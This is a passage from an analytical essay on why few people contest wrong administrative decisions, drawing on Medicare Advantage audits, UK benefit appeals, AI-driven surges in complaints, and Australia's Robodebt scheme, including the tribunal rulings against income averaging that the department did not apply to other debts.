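More generally, let *k* be the contest rate and *v* the overturn rate. If reviewers are always right, the share of denials that were wrong is between *k* × *v* and *k* × *v* + (1 − *k*), or 8 to 98 per cent in the example. The width of this range is 1 − *k*, so only a higher contest rate narrows it. A higher overturn rate moves it up slightly. For Medicare Advantage in 2024 the range is about 9 to 98 per cent, and for marketplace claims it covers nearly everything from 0 to 100.

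Uncontested denials probably differ from contested ones because people choose whether to appeal, so we can't safely narrow the range by assuming the two groups are alike. A patient whose doctor says the request plainly met the rules has more reason to appeal than one who suspects the insurer was right. If patients with the strongest cases are the most likely to appeal, the overturn rate will be higher than the share of all denials that were wrong. But selection can also have the opposite effect, because some patients appeal a weak case when they badly need the treatment, and others with a strong case may be too ill to appeal.

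The table below gives figures for particular kinds of care. The first three rows come from KFF and cover traditional Medicare in the 2022 fiscal year. The others come from KFF's *Medicare Advantage Insurers Deny Prior Authorization Requests for Post Acute Care* (2026), which summarises federal findings on care after a hospital stay.

| Type of care | Programme | Share of denials appealed | Share of appeals that succeeded |
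|---|---|---|---|
| Medical equipment and supplies | Traditional Medicare | 1.5% | 63.9% |
| Certain hospital outpatient services | Traditional Medicare | 6.6% | 22.2% |
| Ambulance transport | Traditional Medicare | 19.6% | 26.3% |
| Skilled nursing facility | Medicare Advantage | 18% | 95% |
| Inpatient rehabilitation facility | Medicare Advantage | 31% | 43% |
| Long-term care hospital | Medicare Advantage | 36% | 36% |

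In both programmes, appeals succeeded most often for the type of care where people appealed least, as one would expect if people appealed only the clearest cases. But the pattern is not very reliable. Appeals over outpatient services were rarer and less successful than appeals over ambulances, and among the Medicare Advantage insurers, Kaiser had the lowest contest rate and the lowest overturn rate, at 51 per cent. The initial decisions may also have been worse for some kinds of care, and appeal data cannot separate that effect from people's choice of which decisions to appeal.

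Even the 800 reversals in the invented example are an uncertain minimum for the number of wrong denials. An insurer may reverse a denial because the doctor has sent a document that was missing the first time, so the original denial may have been reasonable. KFF points out that an insurer may also reverse a denial to avoid outside review. If a Medicare Advantage insurer upholds its own denial, the case goes automatically to an independent reviewer, and losing there lowers the plan's public quality rating. An insurer that expects few appeals might find it easier to give in to the people who do appeal.

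How a review works also affects how often it changes a decision. In 2019 the Department for Work and Pensions started contacting PIP claimants for further evidence during reconsideration, where appropriate. The share of reconsiderations that changed an award rose from 23 per cent in January to 39 per cent in December. The department links the rise to the new approach, so it does not necessarily mean that first decisions got worse that year.

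A decision that survives review may still be wrong. The tribunal overturned 65 per cent of the PIP decisions it heard, and the department had already reconsidered those decisions itself. The tribunal may have heard evidence that the department lacked, and claimants with weak cases had perhaps dropped out by then. Even so, the department's upholding its own decision is not very good evidence that the decision was correct.

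The EU's Digital Services Act, which regulates online platforms, has separate reporting requirements for complaints and errors. All but the smallest platforms must report how many complaints users made about content moderation and how many decisions they reversed as a result. They must also report the accuracy and possible error rate of any automated moderation. To find the error rate, someone has to recheck decisions that users didn't complain about.

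### An audit of uncontested denials

The inspector general of the US health department, its internal watchdog, examined a random sample of Medicare Advantage denials, whether or not they had been contested.

*Some Medicare Advantage Organization Denials of Prior Authorization Requests Raise Concerns* (HHS Office of Inspector General, 2022) sampled the nearly 283,000 denials that 15 of the largest Medicare Advantage insurers issued in the first week of June 2019. The auditors drew 250 denials of prior authorization and 250 refusals to pay for care already provided. They removed 70 that did not belong in the study, such as exact duplicates, which left 247 prior authorization denials and 183 payment denials. Specialists in Medicare's coverage rules checked each file. Where the dispute was about medical need, a physician read the records, and the auditors counted the treatment as necessary only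 if a panel of three physicians agreed.

An estimated 13.3 per cent of the prior authorization denials (95 per cent confidence interval 8.9 to 19.3) met Medicare's coverage rules, so traditional Medicare would probably have covered the treatment. Among the refusals to pay, the share was 18.1 per cent (11.7 to 26.8).

These results show that appeal figures can overstate or understate how many denials are wrong. An earlier report from the same office found that insurers overturned about 75 per cent of the denials that people appealed between 2014 and 2016. That figure would be far too high as an estimate of the share of all denials that were wrong. In 2018, appeals overturned 86,193 of about 1.5 million prior authorization denials, or just under 6 per cent. If the audited week was typical, counting only those denials as mistakes would miss more than half of the errors.

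The audit also measured how many wrong denials the insurers reversed, which is the figure that matters most to the case for reversibility. The 13.3 per cent corresponds to an estimated 1,631 wrong denials in that week. Within three months the insurers had reversed an estimated 343 of them, or 21 per cent, mostly because patients or their doctors appealed. Both estimates come from small samples, so the true share could be a good deal higher or lower, and some reversals may have come later. In the formula for the value of an early check, *q* would be 0.21, and the check would keep 79 per cent of the value it would have if nobody could appeal.

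Insurers reversed every wrong prior authorization denial in the sample that someone appealed, but most of the wrong denials stood because no one appealed them. Providers did somewhat better with wrongly refused payments, recovering about 35 per cent of them within three months, although they bill insurers for a living and had their own money at stake.

Many of the errors involved small sums. One insurer refused a $112 walker to a 76-year-old with post-polio syndrome because its own criteria allowed one walking aid every five years, and the patient already had a cane. Medicare has no such limit, and the physicians found that the patient could not walk safely with only a cane. The decision was more serious than the low price made it look, because the patient was at risk of falling.

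In another case, a programming error led an insurer's system to deny a $108 claim for physical therapy. The system should have sent claims from providers with several taxpayer numbers to a member of staff, but it chose a number itself and treated an in-network provider as out-of-network. No appeal had revealed the error, and the insurer discovered it only when the auditors asked for the file. The insurer then told them that the same error might have affected 163 other claims.

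### Could the uncontested denials be mostly correct?

Insurers replied that the audit and the press coverage of it were misleading. Their trade association, AHIP, pointed out that insurers had approved 95 per cent of prior authorization requests in 2018, and that the auditors objected to only 33 of the 247 denials they sampled (ThinkAdvisor, 2022).

The audit supports them on the main point. Setting aside the 343 reversed mistakes, about 11 per cent of the remaining denials were wrong, so nearly nine in ten were correct under Medicare's rules. The errors are a smaller share of all requests. If insurers deny 5 per cent of requests and 13 per cent of those denials are wrong, they wrongly deny about 0.7 per cent of requests. People who don't appeal are often accepting a correct decision, so it is a mistake to treat every uncontested denial as a hidden injustice.

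The auditors also could not say whether the government would have considered every one of these denials improper. Insurers may use their own clinical criteria as long as these are no stricter than Medicare's, and the guidance at the time did not make clear which criteria were too strict. Some of the 13 per cent may have been lawful denials of care that traditional Medicare would have paid for.

However, the reply does not support the claim that appeals catch the mistakes, because the system was apparently right most of the time but still left most of its errors uncorrected. If every week of 2019 had been like the audited one, these 15 insurers would have wrongly denied about 85,000 requests that year. An 11 per cent error rate among the 3.6 million uncontested denials of 2024 would mean nearly 400,000 mistakes. This second estimate is only rough, because a rule in force from 2024 bars Medicare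 Advantage insurers from using stricter criteria than traditional Medicare, which should have removed one of the main causes of error the auditors found.

The 13 per cent figure also cannot be applied to other systems. In Medicare Advantage, clinical staff review prior authorization requests, and doctors often help patients to appeal. A program that calculates debts from faulty income data could be wrong much more often, and the people who receive its letters may have no one to help them appeal.

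The HHS Office of Inspector General returned to the subject in *Medicare Advantage Organizations Overturned Nearly All Appealed Prior Authorization Denials* (2026), which covers requests for admission to skilled nursing facilities, where patients recover after a hospital stay. It examines 19 companies in June 2024. They had about 86 per cent of Medicare Advantage enrollees, according to PALTmed (2026), a professional body for this kind of care. The companies denied 12 per cent of requests. Patients and providers appealed 18 per cent of the denials, and the companies reversed 95 per cent of those. The reversal rate was 97 per cent for appealed denials by naviHealth, a contractor owned by UnitedHealth Group that handled half of the requests.

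The inspector general concluded that insurers had at first refused some patients care they needed, and expressed concern about the denials that nobody appealed. AHIP responded that missing documents and other administrative problems can also lead to a denial, according to *Health plans challenge OIG's MA post-acute findings* in Becker's Payer Issues. Both could be true, and the published findings can't settle the matter because this time they rest on denial and appeal rates, with no random sample of decided cases. Out of every 100 denials, patients appealed 18 and won about 17. The other 82 include about nine mistakes if they were wrong as often as the uncontested denials of 2019, and 78 if they were wrong as often as the denials that patients appealed.

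## Why do so few people contest?

In the Medicare Advantage audit, appeals worked for the people who made them. The main losses came earlier, between the decision and the appeal.

Before an officer at Centrelink will reconsider the café worker's mistaken $400 debt, she has to receive the notice, see that the decision is wrong, know that she can challenge it, find some evidence (in her case, payslips from two years ago), decide the challenge is worth the effort, and meet any deadline. No step is very hard by itself. But if 1,000 people have wrong debts, and 70 per cent of those who reach each step get past it, then 700 receive the notice, 490 see the mistake, 343 know they can challenge it, 240 have evidence, 168 think it worth the effort, and 118 act in time. The share who contest is 0.7⁶, or about 12 per cent.

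Completely removing one of these obstacles would raise the share of people who contest to only 17 per cent. A small improvement at each step would have about the same effect. If 75 per cent of people got past each step, 18 per cent would contest.

The example unrealistically gives everyone the same chance of passing each step. Suppose instead that half of the people have a 95 per cent chance of passing any step, because they keep records and are used to dealing with officials, and the other half have a 45 per cent chance. The average is still 70 per cent. Now 37 per cent of people contest, which seems much better, but about 99 per cent of those who contest come from the first half. In the second half, fewer than one person in a hundred contests.

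### Naming, blaming and claiming

Sociologists of law have long suspected that most grievances disappear before they reach any institution. Felstiner, Abel and Sarat (1980), in *The Emergence and Transformation of Disputes*, divided the route to a dispute into three steps. In "naming", a person realises that something has harmed her. In "blaming", she holds someone else responsible and believes that something can be done about it. In "claiming", she asks whoever is responsible for a remedy.

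Their main example is asbestosis. Shipyard workers used to take it for granted that they would have trouble breathing after ten years of installing insulation. The condition became a basis for compensation only when they began to see it as a problem. Felstiner and colleagues thought that naming might be the most important of the three changes and the hardest to study, since asking people about an injury they haven't noticed may cause them to notice it.

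A wrong debt is easy to miss in the same way. The café worker reads in her letter that she was overpaid, and if she assumes she reported her hours wrongly, she feels embarrassed rather than wronged. She has then failed at naming, so even a free tribunal with friendly staff can't help her.

Felstiner and colleagues also warned that reforms such as small claims courts and waived fees could increase inequality, because they help only people who have already turned a bad experience into a dispute. The two halves of the invented population show how. If the agency abolished its deadline, so that everyone who reached the last step passed it, the contest rate would rise by about four percentage points in the first half and one point in the second. (The 1980 article is a framework with little data of its own, so it can't say how large such effects are in practice.)

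### Where claimants give up

Research on "administrative burden" describes what makes the steps hard for people. Herd and Moynihan's *Administrative Burdens in the Social Safety Net* (2025) distinguishes learning costs (finding out what a service offers and requires), compliance costs (such as time and paperwork) and psychological costs (the emotional effects of dealing with the state). Their earlier book, *Administrative Burden*, includes stress, stigma and loss of autonomy among the psychological costs. They argue that people with the fewest resources and the greatest needs may struggle most.

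Most studies of people who didn't appeal concern decisions by officials, but decisions by software lead to much the same letters and reviews. One example is British benefit sanctions, which usually stop a claimant's basic allowance for a while, nearly always because she missed an appointment or came late. In *Benefit Sanctions*, a study for the charity Public Law Project, Selman (2022) interviewed 15 claimants and 13 advisers and supporters, and collected 31 survey responses. Twenty respondents learned of the sanction from the official notice, but ten found out only when their money didn't arrive. Most had not known they could ask for an internal review.

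Even a notice that people find clear may not teach them what to do. *Personal Independence Payment Claimant Research* (Barry, Blake and colleagues, 2018) reports three waves of surveys of PIP claimants. In the wave on reviews and appeals, which covered 1,205 people, 53 per cent said their decision letter explained internal review clearly, but only 23 per cent said they knew how to request a review. The sample deliberately included many people who had been through a review, so knowledge among claimants in general may have been lower still.

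Even people who know they can appeal may not do so. Lens's *Seeking Justice* (2009) draws on interviews with 59 welfare recipients in New York who had lost some or all of their benefits. Of these, 45 had appealed and 14 had not. The 14 often recognised the mistake and knew their rights, but thought a hearing would be useless. One said of the officials that "they all side together". In a related set of 28 interviews, summarised in *Administrative Justice in Public Welfare Bureaucracies* (2021), nearly all the recipients believed their sanction was wrong and knew they could appeal. Neither Selman nor Lens had a random sample, and both found many of their interviewees through organisations that help claimants, so it is hard to say which obstacle is more common.

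The people in Lens's study who appealed differed from those who didn't mostly in whom they talked to. Nearly all the non-appealers had discussed the decision with nobody, and one said she didn't like to tell people she was on benefits. The appealers got advice from other claimants, social workers and local groups. In the suburban county where Lens interviewed both groups, the non-appealers were also younger (32 on average, against 38) and more likely not to have finished high school (36 per cent, against 25 per cent). But each percentage represents only five people, so they are not much evidence about education.

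Evidence can be hard to produce even for someone who has a good case. The Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) commissioned 37 interviews with people who had claimed Personal Independence Payment (PIP), 20 of whom had not asked for an internal review. Claimants had a month to request one. In DWP's *PIP Mandatory Reconsiderations* (2026), they describe looking for a printer, waiting an hour and 45 minutes on the phone, and still being on a waiting list for the specialist whose letter they needed. Several had wrongly assumed that the department would contact their doctor. But some of the 20 who had not asked for a review were content with the decision. Seven had received an award, and a few people had never expected to qualify.

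Many people also stop after the internal review. Between 2013 and 2020, internal reviews left 780,000 PIP awards unchanged, and only 46 per cent of those claimants, all of whom had already contested the decision once, went on to the tribunal, according to JUSTICE and AJC's *Reforming Benefits Decision-Making*. When Barry and colleagues asked people why they had stopped there, 37 per cent said that an appeal would be too stressful, 20 per cent that they didn't expect a different result, and 20 per cent that they were too unwell, so the illness behind a PIP claim can also prevent the claimant from appealing.

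People can be put off contesting a decision by a deadline they wrongly believe exists. A claimant can ask for a review of a Universal Credit sanction at any time, but Selman found that few people knew this, probably because most other decisions about the benefit have a one-month limit that the department mentions constantly. Some claimants were also afraid that a challenge would get them "blacklisted".

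Some people contest a decision but are not counted in the statistics. The Child Poverty Action Group's *Mandatory Reconsideration in 2024* (2024) describes "explanation calls", in which a Department for Work and Pensions official phones someone who has disputed a decision, repeats the reasons and asks whether she will accept it. If she agrees, the department registers no review. She usually gets nothing in writing, doesn't hear about her appeal rights, and can't go straight to the tribunal.

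### When the challenge costs more than the mistake

Giving up is often reasonable. Let *S* be the sum at issue, *w* the person's estimate of her chance of winning, and *C* the money value she puts on the time and trouble of a challenge. If she cares only about money, she should contest when *w* × *S* is greater than *C*.

Suppose a challenge would take the café worker eight hours and she values her time at $25 an hour, so *C* is $200. If she thinks she has an even chance of winning, contesting her $400 debt and paying it are equally good. If the debt were $100, contesting it would leave her worse off even if she were certain to win. The smallest errors are therefore the least likely to reach a reviewer, and an error below $200 isn't worth her time to contest, however obvious it is.

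The rule's two conditions, low stakes and reversibility, work against each other, because the lower the stakes, the less reason anyone has to seek a reversal.

Pessimism further reduces the number of people who contest. Selman cites official figures from 2018 in which 81 per cent of sanction appeals to the tribunal succeeded, yet many claimants in the study saw no point in challenging. Those who appealed probably had better cases than those who didn't. Still, someone with an 80 per cent chance of winning should contest anything over $250, but if she believes her chance is 20 per cent, she will not contest anything under $1,000.

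Delay also reduces what a win is worth. A first sanction for missing an interview usually ends seven days after the claimant does what the jobcentre asked, whereas tribunal cases took six months on average in early 2022. Claimants who win get their money back, but no compensation for debts run up or housing lost in the meantime. Selman therefore describes dealing with the immediate crisis and skipping the appeal as a rational choice.

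People also contest decisions for reasons other than money. Several of those who appealed in New York wanted someone in authority to listen to them, and some PIP claimants asked for a review mainly because they were angry. Some small errors therefore get a hearing, but which ones depends on how insulting the decision felt, and that doesn't reliably show whether it was wrong.

The trouble of contesting could help reviewers concentrate on people with good cases, if those who really owe the money know they would lose and so don't spend eight hours on a challenge. The economists Nichols and Zeckhauser proposed a similar idea about benefit applications in 1982. The idea works if people know whether they are in the right and the process is about equally hard for everyone. But sick, busy or poorly educated people may find the same form much harder. Moynihan, in *Is economics changing its mind about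 administrative burdens?*, quotes a study which found that closing local offices made American disability programmes worse at reaching the people they were meant for. That study concerns applications, so it doesn't settle what happens with appeals, but it suggests that hassle is not a very good way of finding the strongest cases.

The calculation also leaves out the benefit to everyone else. Suppose a faulty income rule overcharges 10,000 people by $100 each. If one challenge exposed the fault and led the agency to correct every file, it would return $1 million to them. But the person who brings the challenge gets back only $100 for $200 worth of trouble, so each of the 10,000 has a financial reason to wait for somebody else to bring it.

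### Unpaid quality controllers

This problem is especially relevant in Finland, where the law allows authorities to automate certain decisions on condition that people can challenge them. In *Imaginaries of better administration*, Esko and Koulu (2023) analysed the statements that authorities and others submitted while the government was drafting that law. They found four visions of future administration: understandable, self-monitoring, adaptive and responsible. Almost all of the material reflected the authorities' point of view. Agencies were already automating decisions and needed a legal basis to continue, and the statements contained little about what different kinds of citizens would need.

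*Digital administration turns citizens into quality controllers*, a University of Helsinki article about the study, argues that if the authorities depend on complaints to reveal faults, citizens become responsible for checking that the whole system works, as well as for protecting their own rights. Yet someone who can't tell how a program reached its decision will have trouble knowing when to complain, and people tend to assume that computers are correct. The article presents this as a risk. Esko and Koulu studied what people wrote about a bill, not how often Finns complain, so their work can't show that errors are going unreported.

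The comparison with quality control is still a good one. A factory inspector gets a wage, some training and a sample of the products, while the café worker has one letter and can't tell whether thousands of other people got the same one.

In the exploratory essay *The Invisible Citizen in the Digital State*, Ranchordas (2024), a professor of administrative law, adds that this area of law is invisible to most people and becomes more so as government offices close and forms move online. Someone who once asked a clerk what a letter meant now has to work it out alone.

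### Can the obstacles be lowered?

Earlier research by Lens found that fewer than 1 per cent of welfare recipients appealed in Texas and Wisconsin, and 3.5 per cent in New York State outside New York City, but as many as 21 per cent in the city itself. The city and its suburbs have the same laws and the same state hearing system, but the city has more advocacy groups and client networks, which may explain part of the gap. The city may also have made more mistakes, since 81 per cent of people there got some relief after requesting a hearing, compared with 43 per cent in a suburban county.

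Claimants whom DWP interviewed wanted the review form to come with the decision letter, a way to file online, more time to gather evidence, and a phone call explaining the decision. Some with anxiety dreaded the phone, while others could explain themselves only by talking, so offering a choice of channels would probably help more than replacing one with another. The interviews did not test whether any of these changes would lead more people to contest.

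Legal advice and moral support also seem to matter. Of the people in the 2018 survey who appealed and attended their PIP tribunal, 86 per cent brought someone with them, and in the interviews some who had not appealed said they couldn't find help. But people who look for help are probably more determined already, so it is hard to tell how many appeals result from the help itself. Advice organisations are short of capacity, according to Selman.

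Some changes would remove a step altogether. Selman recommends that officials treat any unclear enquiry about a sanction as a request for review, and that claimants be allowed to go to the tribunal if the department takes too long. Medicare Advantage's automatic referral to an independent reviewer goes further, but a patient or doctor still has to make the first appeal. In the example of 1,000 wrong debts, the share of errors contested would rise from 12 to 49 per cent if the agency handled every step after the person noticed the mistake. Raising the share further would require someone other than the claimant to look for errors.

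### Appeals drafted by AI

Since most of *C* is time and effort, software that writes appeals could change people's choices more than a better letter would. A Computer Weekly writer estimated that using AI to appeal a council tax band (which determines a British household's local tax) would take "one click and about 12p". At that price, even a $5 error is worth contesting. Someone still has to notice the decision and supply the facts, although an assistant that read every official letter and compared it with the person's records could help with that too.

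Appeals and complaints have risen. The same article reports that British benefit appeals have increased by more than 60 per cent since the first AI tools for benefits appeared in 2022, though this doesn't establish that the tools caused the increase. Capital Brief's *AI slop is clogging up Australia's financial complaints system* reports that the Australian Financial Complaints Authority received over 30,000 complaints in the first quarter of 2026, up 23 per cent in a year, and that the authority noted AI-written complaints can contain irrelevant or inaccurate material. Australia's workplace tribunal says its workload has grown by about 70 per cent over three years and attributes part of the growth to AI, according to The Next Web's *Australia’s workplace tribunal says AI-assisted claims have helped drive a 70% workload*.

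Schmitz, Hammond and Chan (2026), in *Characterizing Agentic Flooding of Government Services*, call such a surge "agentic flooding" when AI agents cause it, and distinguish a rise in the number of requests from a rise in their complexity. They collected 84 potential cases in 11 jurisdictions and think flooding is probably already widespread, mostly because language models make text so easy to produce. Local Government Lawyer's *Researchers warn of "agentic flooding" of public services with AI generated communications* explains that public bodies or credible observers blame AI in these cases. The cases therefore don't measure how much of each surge AI produced.

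Complexity may be a harder problem than volume. The Citizen reports in *AI is dumping 150-page complaints on finance ombud's desk* that a financial ombudsman service in South Africa used to get complaints its staff could assess from a paragraph. Some now run to 150 or 200 pages and cite court cases that don't exist, and the companies use AI to write their replies. A limit on the number of requests would not reduce this complexity.

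If most of an agency's mistakes have gone uncontested, a sudden rise in appeals may be the correction that the case for reversibility depends on. But easier drafting helps people with weak cases as much as people with strong ones, and the number of reviewers stays the same. Suppose an agency can review 1,000 appeals a month and starts to receive 1,500. After a year, it has 6,000 appeals waiting, and a new challenger waits six months for an answer.

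Long queues have causes other than AI. *Generative AI in the Employment Tribunal* (Penningtons Manches Cooper, 2026) reports that new single claims in Britain's employment tribunals rose by 39 per cent in 2025/26, while the tribunals completed 12 per cent fewer cases. With fewer cases completed, the backlog would have grown even without chatbots.

Schmitz and colleagues expect governments to be able to stop most floods, but they say the quickest methods, such as charging fees, often make services less accessible. For small debts, a fee would largely bring back the old problem. If a challenge costs a non-refundable $50 and the person has an even chance of winning, no debt under $100 is worth contesting, however little it costs to have software write the letter.

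It may be better to reduce the need for separate challenges. TNO Vector's *When AI floods government services* suggests paying some benefits automatically, so that eligible people don't have to file anything. mySociety's *Responding to AI-driven demand on public systems* (2026) proposes letting one person's request serve others, as mySociety's freedom of information website does by publishing the answers. In the case of the 10,000 people with the same $100 overcharge, the agency would search the other 9,999 files after the first successful challenge.

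## Did appeals correct Robodebt?

After losing one challenge, an agency can search its other files for the same fault. From 2015 to 2019, Australia's Department of Human Services, which ran Centrelink, used a faulty method to calculate welfare debts in the scheme now called Robodebt. A tribunal rejected the method hundreds of times, but the department kept applying it to everyone else.

Most of the facts come from the Royal Commission, which was led by Catherine Holmes, a former chief justice of Queensland, and reported in July 2023. It called more than 100 witnesses and drew about 8,400 exhibits from some 900,000 documents, according to *Justice for Robodebt* (Greggery, 2023), a lecture by one of the barristers who assisted the commission.

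### How averaging invented debts

In Australia, a person's benefit for a fortnight depends on what she earned in that fortnight, which she reports herself. The tax office also has income figures from employers, but these cover a whole year or period of employment. Robodebt compared the two sets of figures. Self Employed Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission Report Excerpts* reproduces the inquiry's account of what happened when they didn't match. The recipient had to go online and explain the difference. If she didn't respond or couldn't explain it, the software divided the employer's figure evenly among the fortnights and treated each share as her actual income. It did the same if she agreed with the employer's figure, which an honest person might well do, since the total could be correct.

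Suppose a worker earns $1,000 a fortnight for half the year, or $13,000 in all, and then loses her job. She spends the other 13 fortnights on benefit and correctly reports no income each time. Her employer's return lists her as employed for the whole year, so averaging assigns her $13,000 ÷ 26 = $500 in every fortnight. Assume, for illustration, that the benefit falls by 50 cents for each dollar of income above $100. The software then calculates that each payment should have been ($500 − $100) × 0.5 = $200 lower. Over 13 fortnights this makes a debt of $2,600, although she owes nothing. The department also charged a 10 per cent "recovery fee", which would bring the demand to $2,860.

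Averaging gives the right answer for someone who earns the same amount every fortnight. It would also have worked for this worker if her employer had entered the exact dates of her job. It fails when earnings are uneven, as they are for many casual workers. Peter Whiteford, an expert witness for the inquiry, explained in Austaxpolicy that students were especially at risk because the academic year and the tax year don't coincide. The method could therefore penalise people for using the benefit as intended, to get through the part of the year when they had no work.

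The department had evidence of the problem before Robodebt started. Its 2014 analysis found that just over 95 per cent of averaged debts differed from the amount staff calculated by hand, according to the Attorney-General's Department's *Summary of the report*, a guide to the inquiry's findings. The percentage does not measure how large the differences were. Before Robodebt, officials seldom used averaging, and when they did, the recipient had usually agreed that the result matched their real income.

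Robodebt also covered far more cases. Compliance officers had been reviewing about 20,000 mismatched files for each financial year, choosing those most likely to involve overpayments and asking employers for records where necessary. Robodebt started with 866,857 mismatches from three financial years, and the department hoped to process most of them online without an officer.

### When silence became a debt

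In most systems, an error remains if nobody contests it. Under Robodebt, failing to respond could also cause the error, because the software then averaged the person's income.

The department knew that many people would not respond. In a pilot in May and June 2015, it tried the process on 2,600 recipients, and about 60 per cent did not respond to its attempts to contact them. The inquiry concluded that if the full scheme had the same response rate, 60 per cent of its planned reviews would end in debts that were probably inaccurate. Staff drafted a brief on the pilot for the head of the department, but a manager stopped the brief.

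The department used averaging in 52 to 66 per cent of debts in the financial years 2017/18 to 2019/20, according to the Attorney-General's Department, though officials later defended it as a "last resort".

People who did respond had to disprove the debt. That could mean finding payslips from as long as five years earlier, which nobody had told them to keep. The department could legally require employers to provide the same records, but under Robodebt it stopped doing so. Its letters did not explain how it had arrived at the debt, and for some periods they had no contact number, according to Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform*. People often could not sort the matter out by phone or at a Centrelink office. The inquiry received evidence that Centrelink refused to review debts unless people produced payslips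 or bank statements.

Officers were also not allowed to check the automated result against evidence that the recipient or her employer had already supplied, according to a Centrelink employee who raised the alarm in January 2017. A recipient could therefore receive a debt even if she had sent in the right payslip years before.

Meanwhile, if a current recipient did not agree to a repayment plan within 28 days of the debt notice, the department began deducting money from her benefit. It could also take a former recipient's tax refund or savings through garnishee notices, most of which its systems generated automatically, and it hired debt collectors on commission. Some clients of Victoria Legal Aid, a public legal service, reported that Centrelink had sent collectors or garnished their payments without their knowledge. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme proposed, among other remedies,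 halting recovery while a debt is under dispute.

Many recipients also felt ashamed. The inquiry found that fraud in the welfare system was minuscule, yet ministers did not distinguish it from the honest mistakes that people with irregular incomes were bound to make. When the scheme was widely reported in early 2017, the government went on the attack in the media, including against recipients who had complained. The inquiry found that Alan Tudge, the minister responsible, had abused his power by using information about recipients in the media to discourage criticism. Anyone thinking of complaining publicly now had to consider that a newspaper might publish information from their file.

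Many people still complained, enough to strain the department's complaints system. Their complaints led to changes in how people dealt with Robodebt, but the faulty calculation stayed. Tudge improved the website and the process, and added a manual step before the software could calculate an averaged debt. From February to August 2017 the department suspended averaging for people who had received a first letter but not finished their review, then resumed it.

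The public argument about accuracy did not help much, because it focused on a figure that could not show how many debts were wrong. About 80 per cent of the first letters sent between July and December 2016 led to a debt. In the other 20 per cent of cases, the department asked about a mismatch and then raised no debt. Critics called that 20 per cent an error rate, which the department denied. The false debts were among the 80 per cent, so the share of debts that were wrong could have been well above or below 20 per cent.

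### 431 rulings against averaging

A recipient who disagreed with an internal review could apply to the Administrative Appeals Tribunal, which heard welfare cases in two tiers. *Mechanisms in the ART Bill to Thwart Robodebt-type Maladministration* (Kyrou, 2024), a speech by an Australian judge, counts the tribunal's decisions on averaging and cites the inquiry's chapter on the tribunal. Between 2016 and 2022, the first tier made 431 decisions in which it was not satisfied that a debt was accurate, because the department had used averaging to calculate some or all of it. In some of these decisions, it also held that such debts were unlawful. In about 114 others, it accepted averaging in the circumstances of the case.

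The tribunal rejected averaging in 79 per cent of the 545 decisions. The other 114 are weak support for the method. According to The Canberra Times' *Like reading your own obituary*, the inquiry found that in those decisions the tribunal did not consider the statutory provisions that might have made averaging unlawful.

The government eventually refunded $746 million to about 381,000 people. The 545 decisions amount to about one for every 700 people refunded. The gap is probably wider, because the refund figure excludes people whose debts the government cancelled before they had paid anything. The Prime Minister of Australia's *Final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme* puts the number of victims at more than 500,000.

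The 0.14 per cent understates how many people contested their debts, because the 545 decisions leave out everyone who complained to the department or asked for an internal review and went no further. Nobody seems to have published a total for those reviews, but the conclusion doesn't depend much on it. Even with 20 internal reviews for every tribunal decision on averaging, the people who asked for one would have been less than 3 per cent of those who later received refunds.

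It is also doubtful that an internal review could have achieved much. A reviewer could accept a payslip and recalculate the debt, but she would have had to conclude that her own department's method was wrong to reject averaging altogether. The New Daily's *Official never read key robodebt ruling* (2023) reported that Elizabeth Bundy, who ran internal reviews, told the inquiry she had never read the tribunal's most important ruling on the subject.

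### Why one person's win did not help the next

Terry Carney, a law professor who sat on the tribunal, made that ruling on March 8, 2017. He had used a legal power to make the department answer specific questions of law, and had invited it to the hearing. It did not attend, and its written submissions left two of his questions unanswered and did not consider whether averaging was lawful. Carney concluded that averaged tax data could not prove that anyone had been overpaid, so it could not create a debt in law. He told the department to recalculate this debt without averaging, using fortnightly salary records, which it had the power to obtain.

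Less than a year after the scheme's online version began, an independent body ruled on a debt that one person had contested. It found that the averaging method itself was at fault, which affected every averaged debt, and it explained how to calculate the debts properly. The case for reversible decisions relies on this kind of correction.

The department's lawyers reviewed the ruling and found no legal error in it, so the department did not appeal. But it did not apply the reasoning to other people either. Officials took the view that they could keep averaging because not every tribunal member had rejected it. Carney ruled against the scheme four more times that year, and in September he learned that the tribunal would not renew his position after almost 40 years. (The inquiry found too little evidence to infer that anyone had removed him to prevent scrutiny.)

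Hardly anyone outside the department could know about these rulings. The first tier sat in private and did not publish its decisions, so the next person with an averaged debt and any adviser helping her could not look up Carney's reasons. The tribunal member who heard her case might not know of them either. According to Kyrou, the department's duty to litigate fairly required it to tell the tribunal about the ruling in later cases, but it did not do so.

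An appeal to the second tier would probably have made the issue public, because that tier usually published its decisions, so the department had a reason not to appeal. In May 2018 one of its lawyers advised against challenging an adverse ruling because a challenge would put averaging "squarely into the public arena" and might undermine the whole approach. Another official, a colleague of Bundy's, had written that if the department let a ruling that wiped out a debt stand, "it will open up Pandora's box", according to The New Daily's *Flawed assumptions underpinned robodebt* (2023). An unchallenged ruling should have affected every similar debt, but it had no such effect because nobody outside the department could read it.

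A rough calculation shows why an agency that thinks only of its budget would rather lose every individual case than treat one of them as a precedent. The average refund was $746 million ÷ 381,000, or about $1,960. If the people who won the 431 rulings had each got back that much, the department would have lost about $840,000. Applying the same reasoning to everyone eventually cost it $746 million in refunds, nearly 900 times as much, as well as the debts it had to write off.

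The department also had no system for bringing the rulings to the people in charge. Its procedures dealt with tribunal decisions one at a time, and nobody had the job of looking for patterns in them. Even a ruling that reached the top of the department could change nothing. When Renée Leon, who had become head of the department in September 2017, heard about one of Carney's rulings, she asked the chief lawyer, "Did we make an error?" The chief lawyer said there had been none. The inquiry thought it reasonable for Leon, who was new to the job, to rely on that answer.

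### An Ombudsman without the documents

The Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about federal agencies, could look at the whole scheme instead of one debt. The office opened an investigation in January 2017.

The most important document was the December 2014 advice from lawyers at the Department of Social Services, which was responsible for welfare law, that debts based on averaged income might not be consistent with the legislation. When the Ombudsman asked for the department's legal advice, the department at first withheld this document. It sent only new advice, which its lawyers had written after the investigation began and which defended averaging as a last resort. It later handed over the 2014 advice but falsely claimed that the scheme had since changed to meet the lawyers' concerns.

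The Ombudsman's April 2017 report did not examine whether the scheme was legal, but it included a letter in which the head of the department said that it was. Both departments then cited the report in the scheme's defence, so an inquiry that might have stopped Robodebt made it look more respectable.

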